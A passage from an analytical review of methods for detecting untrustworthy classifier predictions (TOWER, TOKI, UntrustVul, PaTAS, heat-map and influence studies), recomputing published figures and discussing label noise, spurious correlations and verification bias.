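For IMDb, the signal disappears at 50% noise and returns at full strength, but reversed, at 100%. A model trained on fully flipped labels will call a bad review "positive" because of words such as "dull". A careful reader would see the mismatch, but comparing word embeddings may not reveal it. Words with opposite meanings tend to have similar embeddings because they often occur in the same contexts, as in "a wonderful film" and "a dull film". If "dull" is about as close to "positive" as "wonderful" is, TOWER can't detect that the labels have been swapped.

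In the extreme case, the trust score would depend on the size of the factor but not its sign. The IMDb scores would then form a symmetrical V, falling until 50% noise and recovering by 100%, so a straight line fitted to them would be flat. The same assumption gives slopes of −0.80 for AG News and −0.97 for 20 Newsgroups. Only the order of these slopes is a prediction, because a real trust score would not range all the way from 1 to 0.

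The reported IMDb slopes are still negative, so a pure V can't fully explain them. Another possible explanation is that the class names "positive" and "negative" are vague. They also occur in texts about medical tests and electric charge, so the trust score for film reviews may start low and have little room to fall. The scores at each noise level would help to decide between the two explanations. A recovery after 50% would support the algebra, while five similarly low scores would point to the class names.

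### The test against people

For the final test, Cho and colleagues used pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of general text before being adapted to a particular task. The judges kept 328 predictions, of which they considered 293 trustworthy and 21 untrustworthy, and left 14 undefined. Cho and colleagues released the human-labelled data in June 2024, so other researchers can test their own detectors on it.

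Measured against these labels, TOWER's "trustworthy" verdicts had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.40, and its "untrustworthy" verdicts had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.48. Multiplying each recall by the number of cases that humans gave that label yields 117 correct "trustworthy" verdicts and 10 correct "untrustworthy" ones. The published figures imply the following counts.

| Human judgement | TOWER: trustworthy | TOWER: untrustworthy | TOWER: undefined | Total |
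|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 117 | 60 | 116 | 293 |
| Untrustworthy | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 |
| Undefined | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 74 | 127 | 328 |

TOWER agreed with the judges on 130 of the 328 predictions, or 40%. A program that always answered "trustworthy" would have agreed on 293, or 89%, but it would be useless as a detector because it would never find an untrustworthy prediction. TOWER's precision of 0.92 is less than three percentage points higher than that program's.

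Much of the disagreement comes from the 127 predictions on which TOWER gave no definite verdict. Among the 190 predictions that both TOWER and the judges labelled either "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy", TOWER agreed with the judges on 117 of the 177 they trusted (66%) and 10 of the 13 they distrusted (77%). These rates are considerably better, but a user would get no answer on more than a third of all predictions, including 8 of the 21 that the judges distrusted.

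TOWER's verdicts carry some information. Judges distrusted 13.5% of the predictions that TOWER called untrustworthy and 2.4% of those it called trustworthy. A random sample of 74 of the 328 predictions would include about five of the 21 untrustworthy ones on average, and ten or more less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats the predictions as independent, which may not be quite right when several come from the same model. Still, the result gives the hypothesis about related words some support. But TOWER is not accurate enough for a person to act on a single warning.

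### Sixty false alarms

The 60 cases that the paper describes as falsely labelled trustworthy must be predictions that the judges trusted and TOWER called untrustworthy. The judges found only 21 untrustworthy predictions in the whole set, so TOWER could not have wrongly labelled 60 as trustworthy. Sixty such errors would also have lowered the precision of the "trustworthy" verdict to 0.66 or less, but the paper reports 0.92.

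The correction matters because TOWER's low precision comes mainly from false alarms, whereas the sentence as written suggests that TOWER lets too many bad predictions through. It missed three of the 21 untrustworthy predictions and raised a false alarm on 60 of the 293 good ones, about one in five. Even if it had caught all 21, with the same 60 false alarms and the same four flagged cases that the judges left undefined, only about a quarter of its warnings would have been right.

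### What sampling by verdict distorts

Cho and colleagues used TOWER's own verdicts to choose which predictions would be judged. This guarantees that the judges see enough of the predictions it flags, which might otherwise be rare, but it also causes what medical researchers call verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 more cases.

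Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But the 5 missed cancers came from biopsies of only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so all the patients with normal scans probably have about 50 cancers between them. Similarly, biopsies found 50 cancers in 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, so about 67 of the 100 have cancer. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The precision is two-thirds in either calculation, because it concerns only the patients with abnormal scans.

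By the same reasoning, TOWER's precision of 0.14 is a fair estimate for all the predictions it flagged, but its recall of 0.48 depends on how many predictions with each verdict ended up in the test. If TOWER had called 60% of predictions trustworthy, 10% untrustworthy and 30% undefined before sampling, the error rates in the table would give a recall of 0.29, and the judges would distrust 4.7% of all predictions. If a third of the predictions had received each verdict, recall would be 0.61. The share of trustworthy predictions also changes, but it stays between 81% and 92% for any mix of verdicts, so always answering "trustworthy" would still be hard to beat.

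These corrections are fragile when only a few of the cases a test clears are found to be bad. In Cronin and Vickers's example, changing the number of missed cancers from two to one raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. TOWER called only three untrustworthy predictions trustworthy. With the 60/10/30 mix, its recall would have been 42% with no such errors and 22% with six.

The judges discarded 173 predictions, mostly because of misread texts, and this could affect precision too. Texts that are easy to misread may also be those where TOWER goes wrong or where a classifier uses poor reasons. The 0.14 strictly applies only to flagged predictions that people can judge without much trouble.

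### How an average can work when single verdicts don't

The falling scores are compatible with the poor result in the human test, because the tuning scored whole models and the judges assessed individual predictions. Each model's score was TOWER's output averaged over many predictions.

In the human test, TOWER flagged 48% of untrustworthy predictions and 20.5% of trustworthy ones. At those rates, it would flag about 22% of all predictions from a good model, where 5% are untrustworthy, and about 34% from a bad model, where half are. With 1,000 predictions from each model, chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point difference, so comparing the shares flagged would reliably identify the worse model. But only about 11% of the flagged predictions from the good model would be untrustworthy.

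A detector with a steep slope may therefore still fail on single predictions, even when the noise is a perfect stand-in for bad reasoning. TOWER may also rank real models well even though it fails on single predictions. Checking this would require human judgements of many predictions from each of several models that differ in quality.

### What could have caused the failure

The small number of untrustworthy predictions is the easiest explanation to assess. With only 21 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 28% to 68%, before allowing for how Cho and colleagues drew the sample. A larger test might well change that figure. The interval for the precision of the "untrustworthy" verdict is roughly 7% to 23%, so even its upper end is poor. The false alarms, which account for most of the poor performance, arose among 293 trustworthy cases, too many for bad luck with the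 sample to be the cause.

The judges are another possible source of error. They wrote the paper, so they knew the hypothesis behind TOWER. If this influenced them, it probably made them more willing to trust predictions whose explanations contained words related to the class. That would bring their judgements closer to TOWER's, so it is unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

The judges could also have been too generous. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper about the explanations that language models write for their own answers, cites research on "adversarial helpfulness", in which explanations make wrong answers look right. A list of words from LIME is less persuasive than a written argument, but a judge who sees "wonderful" at the top still has to trust that the model used the word. Some of the 293 trustworthy predictions may therefore rest on bad reasons that the explanation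 didn't show. TOWER would have little chance of finding those cases either, because it works from the same explanations. Its precision would reach one half only if the judges were wrong about 27 of the 60 false alarms.

The switch from simple models in tuning to pretrained ones in testing is a more serious possibility. A pretrained model can make better use of word order and context, such as the "not" in "not bad". LIME may then list "not" or "but", which a person would accept in context but which have no particular connection to any class name. Settings that work for a simple classifier might therefore produce many false alarms on a pretrained one.

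The successor paper, *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024), includes evidence against this as the main cause. In that paper, matching explanation words directly to class names also did badly on multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The change of model may have made TOWER worse, but the approach can evidently fail without it.

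The best-supported explanation is that a class name gives TOWER too little to compare words with. Film reviewers often praise a film by mentioning its pace or its cast, and few of the words they use are close in meaning to "positive". A person knows what makes a review favourable, but TOWER has only the class name, so it will often mark a good reason as unrelated. This is the most common error in the human test.

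*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* tests this fairly directly. One of its benchmarks has 226 trustworthy and 19 untrustworthy predictions, the same counts that Cho and colleagues report for six of their datasets, so the labels are apparently the same. Direct matching with class names recognised 40.3% of the trustworthy predictions and 47.4% of the untrustworthy ones, almost exactly TOWER's recall. Comparing the explanations with keywords for each class instead raised these figures to 93.8% and 73.7%. The threshold for the keyword method came from the same benchmark, which probably inflates its results, and 73.7% of 19 is only 14 predictions. The rise from 40.3% to 93.8% is much stronger evidence, because the keyword method classified about 120 more trustworthy predictions correctly.

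This result weakens the case against noise but doesn't settle it. If none of the 96 configurations could judge film reviews from the word "positive", no method of choosing among them would have produced a good detector. But the ranking on bias noise may have placed much better configurations below the winner. Both could be true, since a ranking can be misleading even when all the candidates are weak.

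Researchers could separate these possibilities by running all 96 configurations on the human-labelled predictions and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from the noise-trained models. If every configuration did badly, the detector would be at fault. If some did well but had shallow slopes under bias noise, the proxy would be at fault. Repeating the comparison with the slopes under label noise would test flipped labels as a way of choosing a detector, which the original experiment did not do.

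The 21 untrustworthy predictions are too few to rank 96 configurations by recall, because the difference between 48% and 67% is only four predictions. The configurations could be compared more reliably on false alarms. With 293 trustworthy predictions, TOWER's false-alarm rate of 20.5% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a configuration with half as many false alarms would be clearly better on this measure.

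## TOKI and the move to human-labelled benchmarks

Cho and colleagues suspected that their kinds of noise might be a poor proxy for real trustworthiness problems. Three of TOWER's four authors and several new colleagues wrote a follow-up paper, *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, which used no noise-trained models. They introduced TOKI, which works much like TOWER but gives each class a list of keywords instead of relying on the class name. They tested it on about 8,000 predictions from ten models, using labels that came directly or indirectly from people.

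### How TOKI reaches a verdict

TOKI builds the keyword lists by clustering words whose embeddings lie close together. A threshold sets how close they have to be. If it is too strict, the cluster for favourable film reviews might contain "superb" and "wonderful" but leave out "gripping". If it is too loose, the cluster fills up with words like "film", which are just as common in unfavourable ones.

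TOKI then sorts the words in an explanation into those related to the predicted class and those unrelated to it, and adds up the weights in each group:

R = total weight of the related words, U = total weight of the unrelated words

The prediction counts as trustworthy if R is larger than U. In an invented example, an explanation for a "positive" review gives "superb" a weight of 0.30, "pace" 0.10, "Tuesday" 0.15 and "the" 0.05. If the keywords cover "superb" and "pace", R is 0.40 and U is 0.20, so the prediction passes. If the words are instead compared only with "positive", and none is close enough to it, R is zero and the same prediction fails.

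Depending on the configuration, TOWER instead averaged the relatedness scores, required most of the words to be related, or accepted a single related word. It could also answer "undefined", whereas TOKI always has to choose.

### Where the labels came from

The benchmark has five parts, and the people behind the labels were not all answering the same question.

| Part | Source of the label | A direct judgement of trust? |
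|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's 2018 study | Crowd workers' guesses at the model's answer, converted to verdicts | No |
| CAMS (posts about mental health) | Overlap of at least 0.5 between the explanation and the words people marked as reasons | No |
| HateXplain (social media posts, some hateful) | The same overlap rule | No |
| Software issues (reports and requests filed with a project) | Reviewers' scores, converted to verdicts | Nearly |
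| New set | Verdicts by three annotators | Yes |

Guessing a model's answer is a different task from deciding whether to trust it. Nguyen's workers could also read the review, so a correct guess may show only that the review was easy to understand.

The overlap rule has a different weakness, which is that annotators may mark a whole phrase as the reason for a label when one word is enough for a model to predict it. If annotators marked five words of a hateful post and the model relied only on the one slur among them, the overlap would be 0.2 and the prediction would count as untrustworthy, although few people would object to a prediction based on that slur.

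Overlap also depends on the explanation method. *LIME-LLM* (2026) compares several methods by how well their word weights pick out the words that people marked. It measures this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On HateXplain, a method that replaces words with fluent alternatives scored 87% higher than LIME, which deletes them. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, LIME's was at most about 0.53, barely better than chance. Labels based on LIME's overlap with the marked words would therefore measure LIME as much as the classifier.

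That leaves the new set as the best evidence on trust. It has 226 trustworthy predictions and only 19 untrustworthy ones.

### Results on the new set

The main measure is the G-mean, the square root of the product of two shares: the share of trustworthy predictions recognised and the share of untrustworthy ones recognised. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and zero for a program that always gives the same answer. The variant without keywords, for which the paper cites TOWER's approach, compares explanation words with the class name. The accuracy figures below follow from the published shares and the sizes of the two groups.

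| Method | Trustworthy recognised | Untrustworthy recognised | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOKI | 93.8% | 73.7% | 92.2% | 0.831 |
| TOKI without keywords | 40.3% | 47.4% | 40.8% | 0.437 |
| Always "trustworthy" | 100% | 0% | 92.2% | 0 |

Using the model's confidence alone, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer, produced a G-mean of 0.312.

TOKI and the program that always answers "trustworthy" make 19 mistakes each, so accuracy doesn't distinguish a fairly good detector from a useless one. The paper's abstract still leads with accuracy, claiming a 142% improvement over the confidence baseline, a figure that doesn't match the paper's results table. Two of the G-means for the software issues also don't follow from the shares printed with them. The figures for TOKI and the variant on the new set are consistent.

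TOKI flagged 14 untrustworthy predictions and 14 trustworthy ones, so half its warnings were right, compared with 14% for TOWER. The variant flagged 9 untrustworthy predictions and 135 trustworthy ones, so 6% of its warnings were right, slightly worse than flagging at random.

The clustering threshold was chosen on the same benchmark. Choosing it on four parts of the benchmark and testing on the fifth would show how much of TOKI's advantage comes from tuning. TOKI caught 14 of 19 untrustworthy cases, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. The variant caught 9 of 19, which gives a range of about 27% to 68%. Because these ranges overlap, the new set is only weak evidence that keywords help catch bad predictions. The evidence that keywords prevent false alarms is much stronger.

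### How much of TOWER's failure was its own

The variant used no noise-trained models. It matched words with class names, as TOWER does, and still performed worse than chance. So the matching was enough to cause a failure without misleading noise.

But the variant differs from TOWER, which could leave a prediction undefined. On the cases where TOWER's prediction and the judges' verdict were both definite, TOWER's G-mean works out at about 0.71, though this figure excludes the cases that were hard for TOWER. The noise-based tuning may have contributed to this result, because the range of scores that TOWER treats as undefined was one of the adjustable settings.

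TOWER has another likely fault, unrelated to noise. Cho and colleagues set its relatedness thresholds with 32,000 pairs of synonyms and 32,000 random pairs. A threshold that separates synonyms from random words may be too strict for words that merely belong to the same subject. For example, "orbit" is not a synonym of "space", but its appearance in a post is a good reason to file the post under "space".

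Most of the failure therefore seems to come from the detector, but that doesn't rule out a problem with the noise. Testing the noise separately would take little effort. On human labels, TOKI is clearly better with keywords than without, so the keyword version should also do better on a useful set of noise-trained models. Running both versions on TOWER's 1,600 models would show whether it does.

### UntrustVul: the same question for program code

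Lam Nguyen Tung, who led the work on TOKI, then applied the idea to software security. The models under test classify a single function of a program as safe or vulnerable and highlight the lines that most influenced the answer. In *UNTRUSTVUL*, Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues (2025) examine whether those lines are related to the actual flaw. They consider only functions that a model correctly classified as vulnerable, so in every untrustworthy case the answer is correct but the highlighted lines are unrelated to the flaw.

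In one example, a function opens a file at line 7 without checking whether the file name is a link to somewhere else. The classifier LineVul was nearly 100% confident that the function was vulnerable, but line 7 received only 8% of the weight. Line 5, part of an error message on a different branch of the code, received 27%.

UntrustVul, the detector, works in two stages. Three language models for code, trained on about 26,000 lines from past vulnerabilities, first vote on whether each highlighted line resembles them. The second stage checks whether a harmless-looking line affects a suspicious one, either by controlling whether it runs or by supplying its data. The score adds up the lines that pass either check:

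T = Σ (s + s′) / (1 + d)

Here s is the weight of the line, s′ is the weight of the nearest suspicious line it affects, and d is the number of steps between them. For a line that is itself suspicious, s′ and d are zero. In the example, line 7 contributes 0.08. Line 3, a condition one step before line 7, contributes (0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 0.07. The total of 0.15 is low, so UntrustVul flags the prediction.

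The answer key comes mostly from patches. For three of the four datasets, the vulnerable lines are those that programmers deleted or changed to fix the flaw, plus the lines that depend on what they added. The fourth dataset, SARD, marks them explicitly. A prediction is trustworthy if the highlighted lines E and the vulnerable lines G overlap enough:

|E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G| > 0.5

This is human evidence about where the flaw is, but no person judged the individual predictions. The rule is also strict. If a function has two vulnerable lines and the model highlights both along with two others, the overlap is exactly 0.5 and the prediction counts as untrustworthy. Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge that overlap only approximates trustworthiness. They chose 0.5 because it gave UntrustVul its best results. This is more worrying than ordinary tuning because the cut-off determines the labels that UntrustVul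 is scored against. UntrustVul still beat the other methods at every cut-off they tried.

UntrustVul's F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 on 115,000 predictions by four classifiers. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the great majority of the predictions were untrustworthy. The published shares of untrustworthy predictions range from 64% to 93%, but the 64% figure is inconsistent with the other results. At that share, the accuracy of 84% for that classifier would limit F1 to 0.89, but the paper reports 0.91. The counts for single types of flaw are easier to work with, and those below are for improper input validation, the largest group.

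| Answer key | Flagged by UntrustVul | Passed by UntrustVul |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy | 25,716 | 6,799 |
| Trustworthy | 165 | 889 |

UntrustVul did well at recognising both untrustworthy predictions (79%) and trustworthy ones (84%). Its F1 is 0.88, though flagging every prediction as untrustworthy would score 0.98. Only 12% of the predictions it passed were trustworthy. That is nearly four times the share in the whole group, so the filter works, but a developer who relied on a passed prediction would still usually be looking at the wrong lines.

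Nguyen Tung and colleagues also retrained models with the irrelevant lines inserted as dead code, so that those lines were no longer a clue. One model's F1 score for finding vulnerabilities in SARD rose from 0.14 to 0.59. An older method that only disguises variable names and function calls achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.56. The new method had a larger advantage on PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, where it scored 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the older method and 0.28 without retraining.

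### Why confidence is a poor substitute

An obvious alternative to these detectors is to distrust predictions with low confidence, which takes little extra computation because every classifier in these tests already outputs its confidence. This rule did badly on BigVul, the classifiers' training dataset. The AUC here is the probability that a method rates a random untrustworthy prediction as more suspect than a random trustworthy one.

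| Classifier | UntrustVul | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| SVulD | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| IVDetect | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| ReVeal | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The last column is one minus the column before it, and shows the result if the rule were reversed. For three of the four classifiers, an AUC near 0.3 means that the confident predictions were the less trustworthy ones, although Nguyen Tung and colleagues conclude that confidence and trustworthiness have little or no relationship. The models may have been most confident when they recognised a shortcut from their training data. UntrustVul beats the better of the two confidence rules by 13 to 18 points, which is substantial but much smaller than its lead over the published baseline.

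Reversing the rule wouldn't make confidence dependable, because the direction changes between datasets. For LineVul, the AUC of low confidence was 0.34 on one new dataset and 0.57 on another. Better calibration, which makes a model right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, wouldn't solve the problem either. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves that a reliable model and a compromised one can have identical accuracy and calibration while their explanations differ arbitrarily in faithfulness. Results from the vulnerability classifiers suggest that something like this is common.

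Confidence would probably do very well on noise-trained models. If an example's class is unambiguous in the clean data, a model that learns the true probabilities from labels with symmetric noise at rate r will give that class a probability of 1 − r. With 20 classes, its confidence would be 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% at the first four noise levels, and about 5% at the last. These values fall almost on a straight line, yet confidence scored 0.312 on the human labels. Models that memorise their wrong labels would be more confident than this, so the real line would be shallower, but a poor detector can clearly achieve a steep slope.

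### Checking the reason as well as the line

Later work on vulnerabilities supports the finding that models often rely on the wrong parts of the code. In *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, Piras, Sotgiu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar overlap measure to several classifiers and found that non-vulnerable lines consistently biased them. They also scored the models against only the location of the flaw, so their results can't show whether a model that highlights the right line has identified what is wrong with it.

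Language models make that easier to check, because they write out their reasons. *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses only test cases for which human experts have verified the root cause. A model's reasoning fails if it identifies the wrong variable as the cause, leaves out an essential causal step, or gives a generic explanation that would fit any code. *Untrustworthiness in LLM-based Vulnerability Repair* (2026) provides labelled trustworthiness data for the related task of repairing vulnerabilities.

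*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) finds that individual reasoning steps contain errors at almost the same rate whether the answer is right or wrong. This holds in all six stages of reasoning it examines. A detector that only tracks accuracy would therefore miss the errors behind right answers.

Expert checking is slow, so *SBVUL* (2026) uses a language model to compare each explanation with the verified line numbers and rationale. Comparing an explanation with a reference answer is a much narrower task than judging trust without one. This narrowing may be necessary, because two language-model judges in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* disagreed significantly when they assessed the same reasoning without a fixed procedure.

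## Whether flipped labels show up in explanations and internal trust scores

A detector that judges models by their explanations can only find faults that change those explanations. Researchers who tune such a detector on models trained with noisy labels assume that wrong labels change the explanations. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested something close to that assumption on image classifiers. They planted several faults, including flipped labels and a spurious correlation, and checked which ones showed up in heat-map explanations, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the prediction.

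### Heat maps of mislabelled images

Adebayo and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 8,600 photographs to tell birds from dogs. Its test accuracy was 94% when trained on clean labels and 88% when they flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared heat maps of the same training image from two models, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with a wrong label. They made the heat maps with LIME and a range of other methods, most of which use gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output.

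The two heat maps looked much alike. Their structural similarity index, which compares the patterns of light and dark in two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps might not help people find mislabelled examples.

That conclusion is reasonable for people looking at the maps, but maps with a high similarity score can still differ greatly. In another test, the same researchers explained pictures of clothing using one network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. For the simplest gradient method, the two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. Both maps presumably followed the outline of the garment. The researchers report no rank correlations for the mislabelled images, so a program that compares rankings might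 still find a difference.

Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled every map to the same range before comparing them. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) starts from the opposite idea, that noisy examples tend to have anomalous explanations, with unusual magnitudes or patterns that are inconsistent across similar examples. Both could be right, since two maps that differ only in magnitude look the same after rescaling.

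Another possibility is that the network never learned many of the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2%. If that figure counts agreement with the flipped labels, a network that learned every correct label and no wrong ones would have scored 90%, so this one must have learned at least 32% of the wrong labels. It may not have learned the rest, and there is no reason to expect a label it didn't learn to change a heat map. Comparing the maps for learned and unlearned wrong labels would test this explanation.

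The experiment is about finding wrong labels in a training set, but TOWER needed a sign that appears in explanations of a noise-trained model's predictions on new examples. Adebayo and colleagues didn't compare the clean and noisy networks' heat maps on test images, so their similarity scores don't show whether such a sign exists.

The spurious correlation was much easier to see. The training images showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could then sort pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, which confirms it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps also gave the backgrounds a lot of weight. Their similarity to the map expected from the background alone ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, depending on the method.

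### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw four dog images at a time, each with the model's prediction and a heat map, and rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

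Unlike the bird-and-dog network, the models in this study all classified ten breeds of dog. The mislabelled model was trained on completely random labels, a far more severe fault than 10% flips. The table gives the median ratings for three heat-map methods.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Random training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

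The mean rating of 1.31 and the median of 2 for random labels with SmoothGrad can't both be right, because a median of 2 would require a mean of at least 1.5. The mean for Integrated Gradients was 1.94, so the two medians may have been swapped. Either way, people firmly rejected the model with random labels but were less sure about the one that relied on backgrounds.

The testers rejected the random-label model overwhelmingly because of its predictions. With ten breeds and random labels, a model should be right about one time in ten, so roughly two-thirds of randomly chosen sets of four predictions would contain no correct answer. Testers could reject such a model without looking at its heat maps. They saw the spurious model on images with the backgrounds it had learned, where its predictions would usually be right. Most of them said its heat maps failed to highlight the part of the image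 they expected, but some still recommended it.

The faults being rated therefore differ in severity as well as kind. The network with 10% flipped labels was 88% accurate, so a random set of four of its predictions would contain no mistakes 60% of the time. Testers would probably have rated such a model much higher. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people may rely less on predictions when they know nothing about the task. A lay person can't tell from an X-ray that a diagnosis is wrong.

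Even with these limits, the two faults clearly show up differently. Random label flips mainly make predictions wrong, and nothing in the heat-map experiment suggests an obvious change in the explanations. A model that relies on a spurious correlation can keep predicting correctly as long as the shortcut works, so the fault has to be detected from its explanations or from its predictions on images without the shortcut. A detector tuned on flipped labels may learn to respond to wrong predictions and then miss a model that makes few of them.

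### When nobody knows what to look for

In the background experiment, the researchers knew where the shortcut was, which users rarely do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the shortcut is unknown in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, in two sets of X-rays and one of dogs. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

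In a new study of 200 people, only some were told about possible spurious signals. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heat maps; TCAV, which tests how much a user-chosen concept matters to a class; or the training examples that most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings, again out of 5.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
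|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With predictions alone, people who had not been warned gave the spurious model the same rating as the normal one. Heat maps and TCAV lowered the rating only to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who knew about the possible signals and had TCAV, which can test for a named signal, rejected the spurious model. This fits the LIME experiment in which students noticed snow behind the wolves, since snow is visible and easy to suspect. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone testing for it.

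Heat maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that puts all the weight on the spurious signal. For dog photographs with a tag, the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 on the model that ignored it. The other three methods scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher on the model that relied on the tag. A tag has sharp edges and strong contrast, which may attract weight in a heat map whether or not the model uses it. The gap was larger for hand X-rays, at 0.09 to 0.21, so heat maps can be of some use.

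*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, proposing a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown spurious signals and arguing that some may be effective. The two conclusions are compatible if explanations contain information that people fail to use. An automatic detector might use it, but would have to learn from examples of models with shortcuts, and models trained on random label flips are a poor source of those.

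### Traces in the training examples

Flipped labels are easier to find with methods that estimate which training examples affected the model than with methods that show which pixels did. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by self-influence, which estimates how much training on an image changes the model's performance on that image. A mislabelled image tends to score highly because the rest of the data doesn't support its label. On average, they had to check 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image, compared with about half in random order. They tried only 50 examples and called for much more testing.

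*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) adds symmetric noise to 5% to 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranks training examples by their estimated harm to behaviour that the experimenter trusts. Influence can be defined in several ways, and how well the ranking finds the wrong labels depends on the definition used. The scores are computed from the labels the model saw, and the record of which ones were flipped is used only to check the results.

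*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tests an internal sign of wrong labels on human mistakes. This sign, the Fisher rank, is roughly the number of independent directions in which a small change to a network's parameters would alter its predictions. Memorising wrong labels raises the rank, and leaving out one example at a time shows how much each contributes. On CIFAR-10N, which contains human annotators' errors, 94.4% of the 100 largest contributors were mislabelled, compared with 39.7% of all the examples tested. Artificial flips produced a closely matching pattern.

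This is good evidence of transfer for finding wrong labels, at least at the top of the ranking. The top 100 don't show how many of the remaining errors the method would miss. A memorised label also doesn't show whether the model makes its correct predictions for good reasons.

### Trust as belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A different approach gives the model a trust score based on how it learned. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) computes such a score alongside an ordinary neural network. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. *There Is Hope After All* (Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan, 2020) introduced a forerunner, DeepTrust, that uses the same logic.

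An opinion in subjective logic has three parts that add up to one: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Suppose someone wants to know whether a source of labels is reliable. Eight correct labels and no wrong ones give the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2). Eight correct and eight wrong give about (0.44, 0.44, 0.11), and no checks at all give (0, 0, 1), which is called a vacuous opinion. To turn an opinion into one probability, subjective logic adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief:

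P = b + a · u

The base rate a is the probability assumed before seeing any evidence, and PaTAS sets it to 0.5 for its opinions. The three examples then have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The last two have the same probability, but probably only the vacuous opinion would change much with more checking.

### How PaTAS passes trust through a network

PaTAS attaches to every input feature and every parameter an opinion on whether reliable evidence supports it. The calculation for one prediction has three steps.

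1. Discount each input by the trust in the parameter it passes through. If the parameter's opinion has probability P and the input's opinion is (b, d, u), the result is (P·b, P·d, 1 − P·(b + d)).
2. Combine the discounted opinions that arrive at the same neuron. For two opinions, the combined belief is (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂) and the combined uncertainty is 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂), so the more certain opinion counts for more.
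3. Pass the result to the next layer and repeat until the output.

For example, a neuron might receive two fully trusted inputs, each with the opinion (1, 0, 0). One passes through a parameter with the opinion (0.6, 0, 0.4), whose probability is 0.8, and becomes (0.8, 0, 0.2). The other passes through a parameter with a vacuous opinion and becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5). Combining the two results gives the neuron a belief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.29.

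This calculation doesn't use the size of a parameter, so an input that has almost no effect on the prediction can affect the trust score as much as one that decides the prediction. The score therefore measures where the model's evidence came from, but not whether a person would accept the model's reasons, which a trustworthy prediction also requires.

Parameter opinions start out vacuous and change during training. After each batch of examples, PaTAS checks the gradients, which determine how training corrects the parameters. A small correction counts as evidence for the parameters leading into a neuron, and a large one counts as evidence against them. This makes sense for label noise because wrong labels keep producing corrections that conflict with the rest of the data. But the signal may fade if a network trains long enough to memorise its wrong labels, since it then needs few further corrections.

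PaTAS also requires an opinion about the labels as input. That opinion determines how much weight the gradients get. It also limits trust directly, because each update multiplies a parameter's opinion by another opinion whose belief is no higher than the belief in the labels.

### The label-flip audit

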